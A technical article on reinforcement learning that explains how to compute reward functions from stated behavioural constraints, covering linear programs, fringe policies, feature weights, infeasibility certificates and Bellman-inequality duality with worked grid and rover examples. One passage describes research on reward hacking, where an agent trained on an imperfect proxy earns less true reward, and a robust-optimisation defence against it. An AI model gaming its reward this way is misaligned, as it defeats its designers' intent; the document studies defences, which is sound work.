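# Synthesising reward functions from task constraints in large Markov decision processes: features, constraint sampling and simulation checks

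## What does exact reward synthesis guarantee, and why does it fail on large problems?

Reward synthesis constructs a reward function from a description of the behaviour that the reward should produce. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. In most other settings a designer has to choose the numbers, and she may know exactly which behaviour she wants but not how much reward to subtract for a scratched wall or a minute's delay. With reward synthesis, she states requirements on behaviour, such as that one plan must score higher than another, and an algorithm computes the numbers.

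For small finite problems, the computation can be exact. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, reduced it to a linear program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard algorithms solve such programs in time polynomial in the program's size. The method either returns a reward function that meets every requirement or correctly reports that none exists. It is difficult to use on large problems because the designer must supply a list of behaviours that grows exponentially with the number of states.

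### Decision processes, policies and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), a start state s₀, a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The environment is the MDP without R. A policy π chooses an action in each state. Policies here are deterministic unless stated otherwise, so there are |A|^|S| of them.

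The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it expects to collect from the start state:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Fixing a single start state costs nothing, because one can always add an extra state whose every action leads into the desired starting distribution.

Now write the expectation out as a sum over states and actions and swap the order of summation, which is harmless since rewards are finite and γ is below one:

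V(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍s,a₎ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π) R(s, a) = Σ₍s,a₎ R(s, a) · [ Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π) ].

The bracket does not contain R at all. It is the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s, and the vector of all these numbers is the occupancy measure of π, here ρ(π). Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ). If one also writes R as a vector with |S||A| entries, then

V(π) = R · ρ(π).

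Value is therefore linear in the reward, and the exact method depends on this. Computing ρ(π) requires solving a system of |S| linear equations, one for each state. Each equation sets the discounted visits to a state equal to γ times the discounted visits that flow into it under π, plus one if it is the start state.

The occupancy measures of all policies, including randomised ones, form a convex polytope in a space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1). This polytope is the convex hull of the finitely many occupancy measures of deterministic policies (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Ordinary planning fixes R and finds the point of the polytope with the highest return. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this procedure, which recovers the policy by dividing each entry of the optimal occupancy measure by the total for its state. Reward synthesis instead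 takes the points as given and looks for a direction R in which certain points lie further out than others.

### Three ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues consider three forms in which a designer might state what she wants.

She may give a set of acceptable policies, which makes all other policies unacceptable. The reward must then give every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. Under the strict reading of this requirement ("equal"), all acceptable policies must also be optimal, and therefore tied. Under the loose reading ("range"), their values may differ.

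Or she may give a partial ordering of policies, in which a few are excellent, some are tolerable, some are to be avoided, and she has no opinion about the rest. A set of acceptable policies, in the strict reading, is an ordering with two ranks.

The third form is a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of N state-action pairs beginning at s₀. This suits goals with conditions attached. Abel and colleagues give the example of reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

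Each form becomes linear constraints on R. The constraint that policy π beats π′ is R · ρ(π) > R · ρ(π′). Trajectories are compared by their discounted returns Σᵢ γⁱ R(sᵢ, aᵢ), and each return is the dot product of R with the trajectory's discounted state-action counts. The trajectory constraints don't depend on transition probabilities.

### The linear program for acceptable policies

For orderings, the linear program has one constraint for each of the designer's comparisons. Sets of acceptable policies are harder to handle because even a small set leaves a very large number of policies outside it. Abel and colleagues avoid most of them by using the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. In the strict reading, their algorithm runs as follows.

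1. From the listed acceptable policies, generate the fringe.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy.
3. Pick one acceptable policy, π₀, as a reference, and for every other acceptable policy π add the equation R · ρ(π) = R · ρ(π₀).
4. For every fringe policy f add the inequality R · ρ(f) + ε ≤ R · ρ(π₀).
5. Maximise ε over R and ε together. If the maximum is above zero, return R; otherwise return failure.

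The variable ε is the margin, the smallest amount by which acceptable behaviour outscores unacceptable behaviour. It is needed because linear programs cannot contain strict inequalities, and without ε, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy all the constraints by making every policy tie. Maximising ε also selects a reward that separates the two groups as widely as possible.

The published pseudo-code omits a constraint that an implementation needs, a bound on the rewards such as −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 1. Without a bound, if R works with margin ε, then 10R works with margin 10ε, so the maximum margin is infinite whenever it is positive. Adding the bound loses no generality, because rescaling rewards doesn't change the preferences they induce and, as Abel and Ho (2026) stress in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, reward numbers have no meaning apart from those preferences. But a margin is meaningful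 only relative to the bound, so anyone who quotes a margin should also quote the bound.

A tiny case shows the program at work. Take two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂, both of which carry the agent to the other state, with γ = 0.9. The agent alternates forever, so its discounted visits to s₀ come to 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 and those to s₁ to 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74. Write π₁₂ for the policy that takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and so on. Suppose that π₁₁ alone is acceptable. Its fringe is {π₂₁, π₁₂}, and the constraints are

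5.26 · [R(s₀, a₁) − R(s₀, a₂)] ≥ ε and 4.74 · [R(s₁, a₁) − R(s₁, a₂)] ≥ ε.

With rewards between −1 and 1, neither bracket can exceed 2, so the largest margin is 2 × 4.74 ≈ 9.47. The program attains it by setting the reward to 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂. The policy π₂₂ has a value of −10, against +10 for π₁₁, even though π₂₂ appears in no constraint.

### Why one-step neighbours suffice

The outcome for π₂₂ holds more generally, and the proof uses the policy-improvement theorem, a standard result about MDPs. If a policy is suboptimal from at least one state, then changing its action in some single state raises its value from at least one state and lowers it from none, so the start-state value never drops. Because there are finitely many policies and each such change is an improvement, repeating these changes always ends at a policy that is optimal from every state, which we call fully optimal.

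If R gives every acceptable policy a strictly higher start-state value than every fringe policy, then at least one fully optimal policy is acceptable. We can reach one by starting from any acceptable policy and improving it one state at a time. Each change produces a neighbour with a start-state value at least as high as before. Every fringe policy has a lower value, so the neighbour must also be acceptable. The policy therefore stays in the acceptable set until it is fully optimal.

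When several policies are fully optimal, showing that all of them are acceptable takes a further step, which Abel and colleagues leave implicit. Changing the action in one state at a time can turn any fully optimal policy into any other, and every policy along the way is also fully optimal because it takes an optimal action in every state. If a sequence that starts at an acceptable policy left the acceptable set, the first policy outside the set would be a fringe policy with optimal value, and no such policy exists.

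Finally, improving any unacceptable policy step by step must eventually lead to a policy in the acceptable set. The last policy before the chain enters the set is a fringe policy, and it is at least as good as the policy the chain began with. Every acceptable policy beats that fringe policy, so it also beats the starting policy. The fringe constraints therefore imply all the omitted constraints. Because the fringe constraints are a subset of the full list, dropping the rest cannot exclude a reward function that works. If the shortened program has no solution with positive ε, no reward function works.

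This proof does not require the acceptable policies to tie, so it also covers the loose reading. Under that reading, each acceptable policy must beat each fringe policy, so the number of constraints is the number of acceptable policies times the number of fringe policies. Adding an unknown threshold c reduces this product to a sum, because each acceptable policy need only exceed c by ε and each fringe policy need only not exceed c.

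Abel and colleagues bound the size of the fringe by |A| times the number of acceptable policies, which is too small. A policy can be changed in any one of |S| states, with |A| − 1 alternative actions in each, so the bound should be |S|(|A| − 1) times the number of acceptable policies. With four states and three actions, a single acceptable policy has eight neighbours, but the printed bound allows only three. The theorem still holds because the corrected bound is also polynomial in the size of the environment and the number of acceptable policies.

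Efficient synthesis depends on letting rewards take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that if each reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward satisfies a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists unless one also exists for thousands of other problems for which none has been found. The proof encodes a satisfiability problem from logic as a one-decision MDP.

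The result also applies only to the environment that the occupancy measures came from. A designer who is unsure which of several environments the agent will face can combine the constraints from all of them in one program. But Abel and colleagues construct a task and two three-state environments for which a suitable reward exists in each environment, yet no single reward that depends only on the state works in both.

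### Tasks that no reward expresses

The verdict of failure is not a formality. Return to the two alternating states and let the task be to choose each action in exactly one state, so that π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable and π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not. Writing out the four values gives

V(π₁₁) = 5.26 R(s₀, a₁) + 4.74 R(s₁, a₁)
V(π₂₂) = 5.26 R(s₀, a₂) + 4.74 R(s₁, a₂)
V(π₁₂) = 5.26 R(s₀, a₁) + 4.74 R(s₁, a₂)
V(π₂₁) = 5.26 R(s₀, a₂) + 4.74 R(s₁, a₁).

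For any R, V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂). The task requires V(π₁₂) ≥ V(π₁₁) + ε and V(π₂₁) ≥ V(π₂₂) + ε, and adding these gives 0 ≥ 2ε. The best margin is therefore zero, and the program returns failure under both the strict and the loose reading. Changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not help, because a Markov reward cannot make which action is better in one state depend on what the policy does in the other.

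The same four equations show that the strict and loose readings give different results when only π₂₂ is unacceptable. In the strict reading, V(π₁₁), V(π₁₂) and V(π₂₁) must be equal. Then V(π₂₂) = V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) − V(π₁₁) equals them too, so no reward function can give π₂₂ a lower value. In the loose reading, a reward of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ is enough, because it gives the acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 and gives π₂₂ a value of 0.

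Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that a reward with a pass mark can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups' occupancy measures do not intersect. In the two-state task they do intersect, because the acceptable pair has the same midpoint as the unacceptable pair. Miura also shows that adding a second reward signal makes the task expressible. Suppose a₂ earns 1 on the first signal and −1 on the second, and a policy must total at least 2 on the first and at least −8 on the second. The first total is 0 for π₁₁, 10 for π₂₂ and close to 5 for the two acceptable policies. The second total is the negative of the first, so π₁₁ fails the first mark, π₂₂ fails the second, and only the acceptable policies pass both.

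A task can also fail for a more mundane reason, which matters more in practice. If two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, their occupancy measures are identical, and every reward function gives them the same value. No reward function can therefore satisfy a designer who accepts one and rejects the other. Miura calls a task consistent when it contains no such pair.

Failure therefore reflects a limit of Markov rewards, not of the task itself. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) identifies the conditions under which preferences admit a Markov reward, namely the classical axioms of expected-utility theory and one further axiom about time. Designers whose preferences break those conditions can use other formalisms. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of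 them and concludes that none is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

To test how often tasks can be expressed, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point, mostly in environments with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, and ran the linear program on each set. In nearly all settings, some tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks was clearly higher under the loose reading than under the strict one, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that these trends may be particular to the environments they sampled. A random set of policies is also an odd model of what a person wants, so the experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are common among arbitrary ones but provides little evidence about the tasks designers actually have. In a second experiment, a standard learning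 algorithm, Q-learning, quickly found one of two acceptable policies in a 4 by 3 grid under a synthesised reward. All of these experiments need little computation; an environment with four states and three actions, for example, has only 81 policies.

### A grid of a hundred cells

In a 10 by 10 grid, an agent starts in one corner and has four actions, one for each direction. Moves are deterministic, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. Some cells are hazards. Entering the far corner ends the episode. The task rule is that the agent must reach the far corner without entering a hazard.

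A suitable reward exists, at least in the loose reading, and anyone can write it down. Pay +1 for the move into the far corner, −1 for every move into a hazard and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.95. A deterministic policy that returns to a cell will loop forever, so a successful route visits no cell twice and takes at most 99 moves; its value is at least 0.95 to the power 98, or a little over 0.006. A policy that never arrives earns at most 0. A policy that crosses a hazard and arrives later earns less than 0, because the penalty comes first and discounting has shrunk it less. All acceptable policies therefore beat all unacceptable ones, by a margin above 0.006 on a reward scale of −1 to 1. (The strict reading fails wherever there is room to manoeuvre. If all safe routes were optimal, every move on a safe route would be an optimal move. Some safe routes go from one cell to its neighbour and others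 go back the other way, so an agent that shuttled between the two cells forever would be making only optimal moves and would tie with those that arrive.)

Finding this reward with the linear program would be impractical because the designer has to list the acceptable policies, and the grid has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The number of unknowns is manageable (400 reward entries, the margin and perhaps a pass mark).

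Suppose she tries to save effort by submitting a single policy as the entire acceptable set. The policy follows a safe route of 18 moves, the shortest possible. Its fringe contains only 300 neighbours, one for each of the three alternative actions in each of 100 states. Only 54 of these change a move on the route. The other 246 change the action in a cell that the agent never visits, or in the far corner, where the episode is over. They have the same occupancy measure as the policy she listed, so their constraints are R · ρ + ε ≤ R · ρ. The maximum margin is therefore zero, and the program returns failure, which is correct for the task she submitted but doesn't help with the task she had in mind.

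To be consistent, she must list every policy that follows the route. The route fixes the action in 18 cells and leaves 82 free, so a single route gives 4⁸² policies, about 2.3 × 10⁴⁹. The exact method's running time is polynomial in the number of listed policies, so the method is impractical when a ten-word rule stands for a list this long.

Merging policies with the same occupancy measure, and keeping one for each route, still leaves a very large number of policies. An empty 10 by 10 grid has about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ routes from corner to corner that visit no cell twice, and scattered hazards remove only some of them. Restricting the rule to shortest routes reduces the number to a manageable 48,620 at most, but the limit on a 20 by 20 grid is 3.5 × 10¹⁰. Merging also depends on deterministic moves. If the agent sometimes slips sideways, it can end up in cells far from its route. The actions it takes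 there affect its value, and policies that had the same occupancy measure under deterministic moves can now have different ones.

Rules of this kind are the normal way to say what is acceptable. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, studied rules that allow certain actions in each state and apply only in states the policy actually visits, as in the grid task. Their designer already has a reward function and wants the smallest change to it that makes every near-optimal policy an allowed one. They proved that even approximating the smallest change, within a factor that grows nearly as the square root of |S||A|, is NP-hard, and they trace the difficulty to the exponential number of policies that such a rule can allow. Finding some reward that meets their requirement, without minimising the change, is much easier, since the designer can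 choose one allowed policy and make it the only near-optimal one, apart from policies that differ from it only in unvisited states. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out synthesis from rules, but it shows that a short description of the acceptable set is not, in general, a reason to expect a fast algorithm.

Comparing trajectories instead of policies does not avoid the scaling problem. With deterministic moves, the grid has 4ᴺ trajectories of length N, which is 6.9 × 10¹⁰ for N = 18. If each action can lead to three different cells, the count is 4ᴺ × 3ᴺ⁻¹, or about 8.9 × 10¹⁸ for the same N. Trajectories also have no fringe, because the argument for neighbours depends on policy improvement and does not apply to single sequences of moves, so the program must include every comparison the designer cares about.

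The grid has few unknowns but an enormous number of constraints. Larger problems also have many unknowns. A robot with ten sensors of ten readings each has 10¹⁰ states, too many to give each its own reward, which is one reason to build rewards from a few features. Each such simplification risks losing at least one of the four properties that the exact method provides.

The first is *soundness*: if the method returns a reward, that reward satisfies every task constraint, including those on policies that the program leaves out. The second is *completeness*: if the method reports failure, no reward function of states and actions satisfies the constraints, so the designer has to change the task or the formalism. The third is a *known margin*, which the method computes on a fixed reward scale and makes as large as that scale permits. The margin matters when the agent finds only a near-optimal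 policy. The last is *polynomial running time in the listed input*. This guarantee still holds on the grid, but the input there contains more than 10⁴⁹ policies, which is too many to list.

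## What is gained and lost by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features?

A robot with 10¹⁰ states is too large for a table of rewards, but a designer can describe each state and action by a short list of numbers, its features, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them. One feature might be 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise, and another might be the charge it draws from the battery. The designer picks the features and the program finds the weights. (These features describe rewards. Basis functions, which approximate a planner's values, are a separate device.)

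The weighted-sum form comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from observed good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a linear approximation of the reward so that a linear program could handle a possibly infinite state space. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then based their method on the features' expected totals. Their example was motorway driving, where a competent driver trades off speed, following distance and lane changes but can't put numbers on any of them. Reward synthesis uses the same algebra but starts from stated requirements instead of demonstrations.

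### Fewer unknowns, as many constraints

Let φ(s, a) be the vector of d features and w the vector of weights, so that R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). Substituting this into the formula for a policy's value gives

V(π) = Σ₍s,a₎ ρ(π)(s, a) [w · φ(s, a)] = w · [ Σ₍s,a₎ ρ(π)(s, a) φ(s, a) ] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted sum of each feature. The constraint that an acceptable policy π beats an unacceptable policy π′ becomes

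w · [μ(π) − μ(π′)] ≥ ε.

The bracketed term is a fixed vector with d entries, called the difference vector δ here. Comparisons of trajectories take the same form but use each trajectory's own discounted feature totals instead of the expectations.

Writing the reward as a weighted sum of d features reduces the number of unknowns from |S||A| to d. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a 128 by 128 grid, which has 16,384 states, into 64 square blocks with one feature each, leaving 64 weights to find. Their bounds on the number of iterations and the number of expert demonstrations grow with the number of features and do not depend on the number of states.

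Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features leaves the number of constraints unchanged, because the designer still has one for each comparison. In the grid of a hundred cells, two features are enough, one for entering the far corner and one for entering a hazard, and the obvious weights are w = (1, −1). There are still 4¹⁰⁰ policies, although many of them now share a difference vector. An acceptable policy whose route takes k moves has feature expectations (0.95ᵏ⁻¹, 0), and k must be an even number from 18 to 98, so the acceptable policies have at most 41 distinct vectors of feature expectations. But that count relies on facts about this particular grid, which a general algorithm would have to discover.

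Features also let a designer use one set of weights in any environment where the features can be computed, whereas a reward table fits only the state space it was written for. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use this to combine experts who work in different environments. Each expert contributes constraints on the same weights, computed from her own environment. A designer can combine her requirements for several environments in the same way, though the guarantee still covers only the environments she includes.

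### Fixing the scale of the weights

The weights need a normalisation for the same reason that the exact method needs a bound on the rewards: doubling w doubles every margin.

Suppose a rover's designer has three features, which count the sandy, rocky and soft-sand cells the rover enters. A soft-sand cell also counts as sandy. At one fork in the terrain, crossing a cell of firm sand must score higher than crossing a cell of rock, which wears the wheels. At another fork, crossing two cells of rock must score higher than crossing two of soft sand, where the rover could sink. If we ignore discounting over so few moves, the difference vectors are (1, −1, 0) for the first comparison and (−2, 2, −2) for the second.

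An *L1 bound* requires the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng assume it in their theory because, with features between 0 and 1, it keeps every reward between −1 and 1. It fits in a linear program if each weight is written as the difference of two non-negative numbers, and it tends to leave many weights at zero. Abbeel and Ng's implementation instead bounds the Euclidean length of w, which makes the problem a quadratic program, the same one that a support vector machine solves to separate two sets of points. A *box*, which Huang and colleagues use, requires each weight to lie between −1 and 1. It is simpler to state, but it allows a state with d active features to have a reward as large as d.

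A *linear normalisation* fixes the value of a linear expression in the weights. For example, w₃ = −1 makes the reward for soft sand exactly one unit lower than for firm sand. This takes only one equation, but the designer must know the weight's sign. With w₃ = +1, the rover's program would report failure even though suitable weights exist. One equation also leaves the other weights unbounded, so the margin can be infinite. Setting w · δ̄ = 1, where δ̄ is the average of the difference vectors, avoids both problems, because suitable weights have a positive product with every difference vector and hence with the average, and no margin can exceed 1. However, the designer needs the whole list of difference vectors before she starts.

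She can also bound the rewards themselves, as the exact method does, with two inequalities for each distinct feature vector. These are the best margins for the rover:

| Normalisation | Weights (sand, rock, soft sand) | Rewards for firm sand, rock, soft sand | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 bound | 0.4, 0, −0.6 | 0.4, 0, −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Box | 0.67, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0, −0.33 | 0.67 |
| w₃ = −1 | 0.67, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0, −0.33 | 0.67 |
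| Rewards from −1 to 1 | 1, −0.33, −2 | 1, −0.33, −1 | 1.33 |

In every row the margin is two-thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest reward, so the large differences in the last column come only from the scale of the rewards. A full reward table on the scale of −1 to 1 would reach a larger margin of 2, because it could penalise rock at one fork and reward it at the other, while the features force all rock to have the same reward. So even when suitable weights exist, using features may reduce the margin.

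A penalty on large rewards cannot replace normalisation. Ng and Russell capped the rewards and also subtracted such a penalty from their objective. According to Skanda Vaidyanath's review of their paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the best reward is zero everywhere once the penalty's coefficient passes a certain threshold.

### When no weights exist

Suitable weights have a positive inner product with every difference vector, so all the difference vectors lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Such weights exist exactly when zero lies outside the convex hull of the difference vectors.

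If w · δ ≥ ε for every difference vector δ, then w · x ≥ ε for every weighted average x of them, so no such average is zero. Conversely, suppose that zero is outside the hull, and let p be the point of the hull nearest to the origin. Every point x of the hull satisfies p · x ≥ p · p, because otherwise a short step from p towards x would reach a point of the hull nearer to the origin. Since p · p is positive, w = p satisfies every constraint.

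The same picture gives the size of the margin. Under a bound on the Euclidean length of w, the best margin is the Euclidean distance from the origin to the hull. An L1 bound means measuring that distance by the largest absolute coordinate instead, and a box means measuring it by the sum of the absolute coordinates. For the rover, four-fifths of (1, −1, 0) plus one-fifth of (−2, 2, −2) is (0.4, −0.4, −0.4), whose largest absolute coordinate is the 0.4 in the table.

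If zero lies inside the hull, there are non-negative numbers λⱼ that add up to 1 and satisfy Σⱼ λⱼ δⱼ = 0. These numbers are a certificate of failure, which anyone can check by computing the sum. By Carathéodory's theorem, a certificate never needs more than d + 1 difference vectors. With 20 features, 21 comparisons are enough to prove failure, even if the full task contains 10⁶⁰ of them. A linear-programming solver computes the λⱼ anyway, as the dual variables of the constraints. Abbeel and Ng use Carathéodory's theorem to reduce the number of candidate policies that a person has to inspect.

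The strict reading of a task, which requires all acceptable policies to tie, is more demanding. Each tie is an equation w · δ = 0, where δ is the difference between two policies' feature expectations. With d features, d independent equations leave only w = 0. For example, if there are 20 features and the feature expectations of 21 policies differ in 20 independent directions, the policies can all tie only if every weight is zero.

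Now suppose that the rover's designer never thought of the soft-sand feature. The difference vectors shrink to (1, −1) and (−2, 2), and the constraints are

w₁ − w₂ ≥ ε and −2w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ ε.

Doubling the firm-sand constraint and adding the soft-sand constraint gives 0 ≥ 3ε, so no positive margin is possible. The certificate is λ = (2/3, 1/3). A safe cell of firm sand and a hazardous cell of soft sand both have the features (1, 0), so every choice of weights gives them the same reward. The constraints therefore require sand to be better than rock at one fork and worse at the other. Discounting would rescale the two vectors, but they would still point in opposite directions.

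### Which answers to trust

A weighted sum of features is still a reward function, so the synthesis remains sound as long as the program imposes every constraint. The argument that one-step neighbours are enough also applies, because it holds for every reward function.

Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features weakens completeness. If synthesis fails, no weights on these features satisfy the task, but a reward table still might, as one does for the rover.

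How close must the features come to a reward that works? Suppose that some table R satisfies the constraints with margin m, and that a weighted sum of features is within η of R in every state and action. A policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its value moves by at most η/(1 − γ), and the gap between two policies moves by at most twice that. The weighted sum is therefore certain to work if

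η < m(1 − γ)/2.

With the hundred-cell grid's margin of 0.006 and discount factor of 0.95, η would have to be below 0.00015, on a reward scale from −1 to 1. Abbeel and Ng have a milder result for apprenticeship: if the true reward lies outside the span of the features, their algorithm does worse than the expert by at most a constant times the largest error. That is reassuring for someone who wants a high value, and much less so for a designer whose comparisons can flip when a value moves slightly. (In their grid experiments the true reward was a weighted sum of the features by construction, so the experiments say nothing about missing ones.)

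If no weights satisfy a subset of the constraints, the whole task is infeasible with these features, because if zero lies in the convex hull of some of the difference vectors, it also lies in the hull of all of them. Weights that do satisfy a subset may still violate the constraints that were left out. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes each piece of feedback as confining the reward to a set, and several pieces as confining it to the intersection of their sets, which is no larger than any of them. If the rover's designer has two features and leaves out the soft-sand comparison, the program returns w = (0.5, −0.5) with a margin of 1. With these weights, the omitted comparison evaluates to −2, and the rover drives into the soft sand.

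A designer who can check only a few thousand of 10⁶⁰ comparisons may still be able to prove that no weights satisfy them all, if she has exact feature expectations. If she estimates them by simulation, a combination that comes out near zero is weaker evidence. To prove that some weights do satisfy all the comparisons, she needs a further argument about the ones she didn't check.

### Allowing some constraints to fail

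A designer whose program fails can relax it. She fixes ε in advance, gives each constraint a slack variable ξⱼ ≥ 0, and minimises the total slack subject to

w · δⱼ ≥ ε − ξⱼ for every j.

This program always has a solution. If ξⱼ is at most ε, the acceptable policy still scores at least as high as the unacceptable one, though by less than she asked. If ξⱼ is larger than ε, the unacceptable policy scores higher. If she sets ε no higher than the best margin that her normalisation allows, the total slack is zero exactly when suitable weights exist. The program therefore still finds suitable weights whenever the task is feasible.

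On an infeasible task the designer gives up soundness, and the program's choice of which constraint to break can be arbitrary. For the two-feature rover, only a = w₁ − w₂ matters, and the program here breaks the comparison with the shorter difference vector. The firm-sand comparison needs slack of ε − a and the soft-sand comparison needs ε + 2a, whenever these are positive. The total is smallest at a = −ε/2, where the rover avoids all sand and only the firm-sand comparison fails. The program reaches this cautious result without taking the danger of sinking into account. If the firm-sand and rock routes at the firm-sand fork had each been three cells long instead of one, the firm-sand vector would have been (3, −3). The minimum would then have been at a = ε/3, and the rover would have preferred soft sand to rock. If both vectors had the same length, a reward of zero would be among the best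 solutions.

The designer can correct for this by penalising slack more heavily on the comparisons that matter most. Where feasible, it is better to allow no slack on the safety comparisons and allow it only on the others, so that soundness still holds for the safety comparisons.

Ng and Russell relaxed their constraints because the features may be unable to express a suitable reward. They maximised a sum in which each shortfall counts double and each surplus counts once. This rule is riskier than slack variables because a large surplus in one state can offset a shortfall in another, so the program may break a requirement even when other weights would meet every requirement. Relaxation is still used. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) augments some constraints so that its program can handle expert trajectories that are strongly inconsistent with optimal behaviour.

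### Using the certificate to find a missing feature

Slack leaves the features as they are. The certificate can help the designer to repair them, because it picks out at most d + 1 comparisons that conflict. Take those comparisons and apply the same numbers λⱼ to the full occupancy measures:

Δ = Σⱼ λⱼ [ρ(πⱼ) − ρ(π′ⱼ)].

Δ has one entry for each state and action. If every entry is zero, then Σⱼ λⱼ [V(πⱼ) − V(π′ⱼ)] is zero under every reward function, so no reward table satisfies the task and no new feature can help. This happens in the task of choosing each action in exactly one of two alternating states, where the occupancy measures cancel completely with λ = (1/2, 1/2).

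If Δ has nonzero entries, the designer can look at where they are. For the rover, Δ is 2/3 on the cell of firm sand and −1/3 on each of the two cells of soft sand. The entries for rock are −2/3 at one fork and 1/3 on each of two cells at the other. The positive and negative entries for sand cancel because the features treat all sand alike. Any new feature f with f · Δ ≠ 0 invalidates this certificate. An indicator for soft sand has f · Δ = −2/3, and adding it restores the three-feature program, which has a solution.

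If another certificate remains after the repair, the designer repeats the step. Every existing feature f has f · Δ = 0, so a new feature that breaks the certificate cannot be a weighted sum of the old ones. After at most |S||A| additions, the features can express every reward table, so if the method still fails, no reward table can express the task. This restores completeness, but in the worst case the designer needs as many features as the full table has entries, the size she was trying to avoid.

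The algebra does not determine which new feature to add. A feature for the rover's distance from its base would also invalidate the certificate if the two forks were at suitable distances, but it would be of little use on other terrain. Products of existing features are often worth trying. For example, no weights on separate features for sand and standing water could make dry sand good, wet rock harmless and wet sand bad, but adding the product of the two as a third feature would make this possible.

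### Worst-case weights that a person can read

Many sets of weights usually satisfy the constraints, and the solver's choice among them can matter in situations the comparisons didn't cover. Huang and colleagues therefore look for a policy that does well under the least favourable weights consistent with the agent's information. In their example, an expert takes a top route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. If both rewards remain possible, the bottom route is safer because its worst case is 90 rather than 70.

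Lazzati and Metelli extend this worst-case reasoning to reward learning in general, using reward tables. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply it with known linear features. They address reward hacking, in which an agent trained on an imperfect proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy. They train the agent against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If that reward can be any table, it may be implausible and hard to interpret, so a second version of their method restricts it to a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. They normalise the reward to mean zero and variance one under the reference policy, which is a quadratic condition, unlike the linear bounds above.

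Writing the reward as a weighted sum lets a person read the worst case. In a traffic simulation, the worst case consists of weights on speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles, and a large weight shows which feature leaves the policy most vulnerable. The version with linear features also had the highest worst-case return of the methods Liu and colleagues compared, as long as the worst case used only the proxy's features. They then let the worst case use the features of the true reward, which in the traffic simulation include commuting time instead of speed. The linear version did worse on this test because its agent had been trained only for different weightings of the proxy's features, which do not include commuting time. The results of the version without features hardly changed.

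## Can exponentially many policy constraints be handled without sampling them?

Features reduce the unknowns to a few weights, but the hundred-cell grid still has 4¹⁰⁰ policies. The designer doesn't have to write a constraint for each. If one policy must beat a large group of others, it only has to beat the best of them, and planning algorithms find best policies without listing the alternatives. Linear-programming duality builds the planning problem into the synthesis program, while constraint generation repeatedly runs a separate planner to find constraints that the current reward violates.

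### One number per state

Suppose that a policy π₀ must score at least as high as every other policy, so that R · ρ(π₀) ≥ R · ρ(π) for all π. These constraints hold exactly when there is a function V, with one number for each state, such that

V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a, and

V(s₀) ≤ R · ρ(π₀).

The inequalities in the first line are the Bellman inequalities. They imply that, under any policy π, V(s₀) is at least the expected first reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Repeating this for n steps shows that V(s₀) is at least the expected discounted reward over those steps plus γⁿ times the expected V of the state reached. The last term vanishes as n grows, so V(s₀) ≥ R · ρ(π). Combined with the second line, this means that π₀ is at least as good as every π. Conversely, if π₀ is the best policy, let V(s) be the highest value that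 any policy can achieve from s. This V satisfies the Bellman inequalities, and V(s₀) equals the value of π₀.

On the grid, 401 inequalities and 100 extra unknowns are exactly equivalent to the 4¹⁰⁰ constraints. The program is linear because it never multiplies R by V, and it remains linear if R(s, a) is a weighted sum of features.

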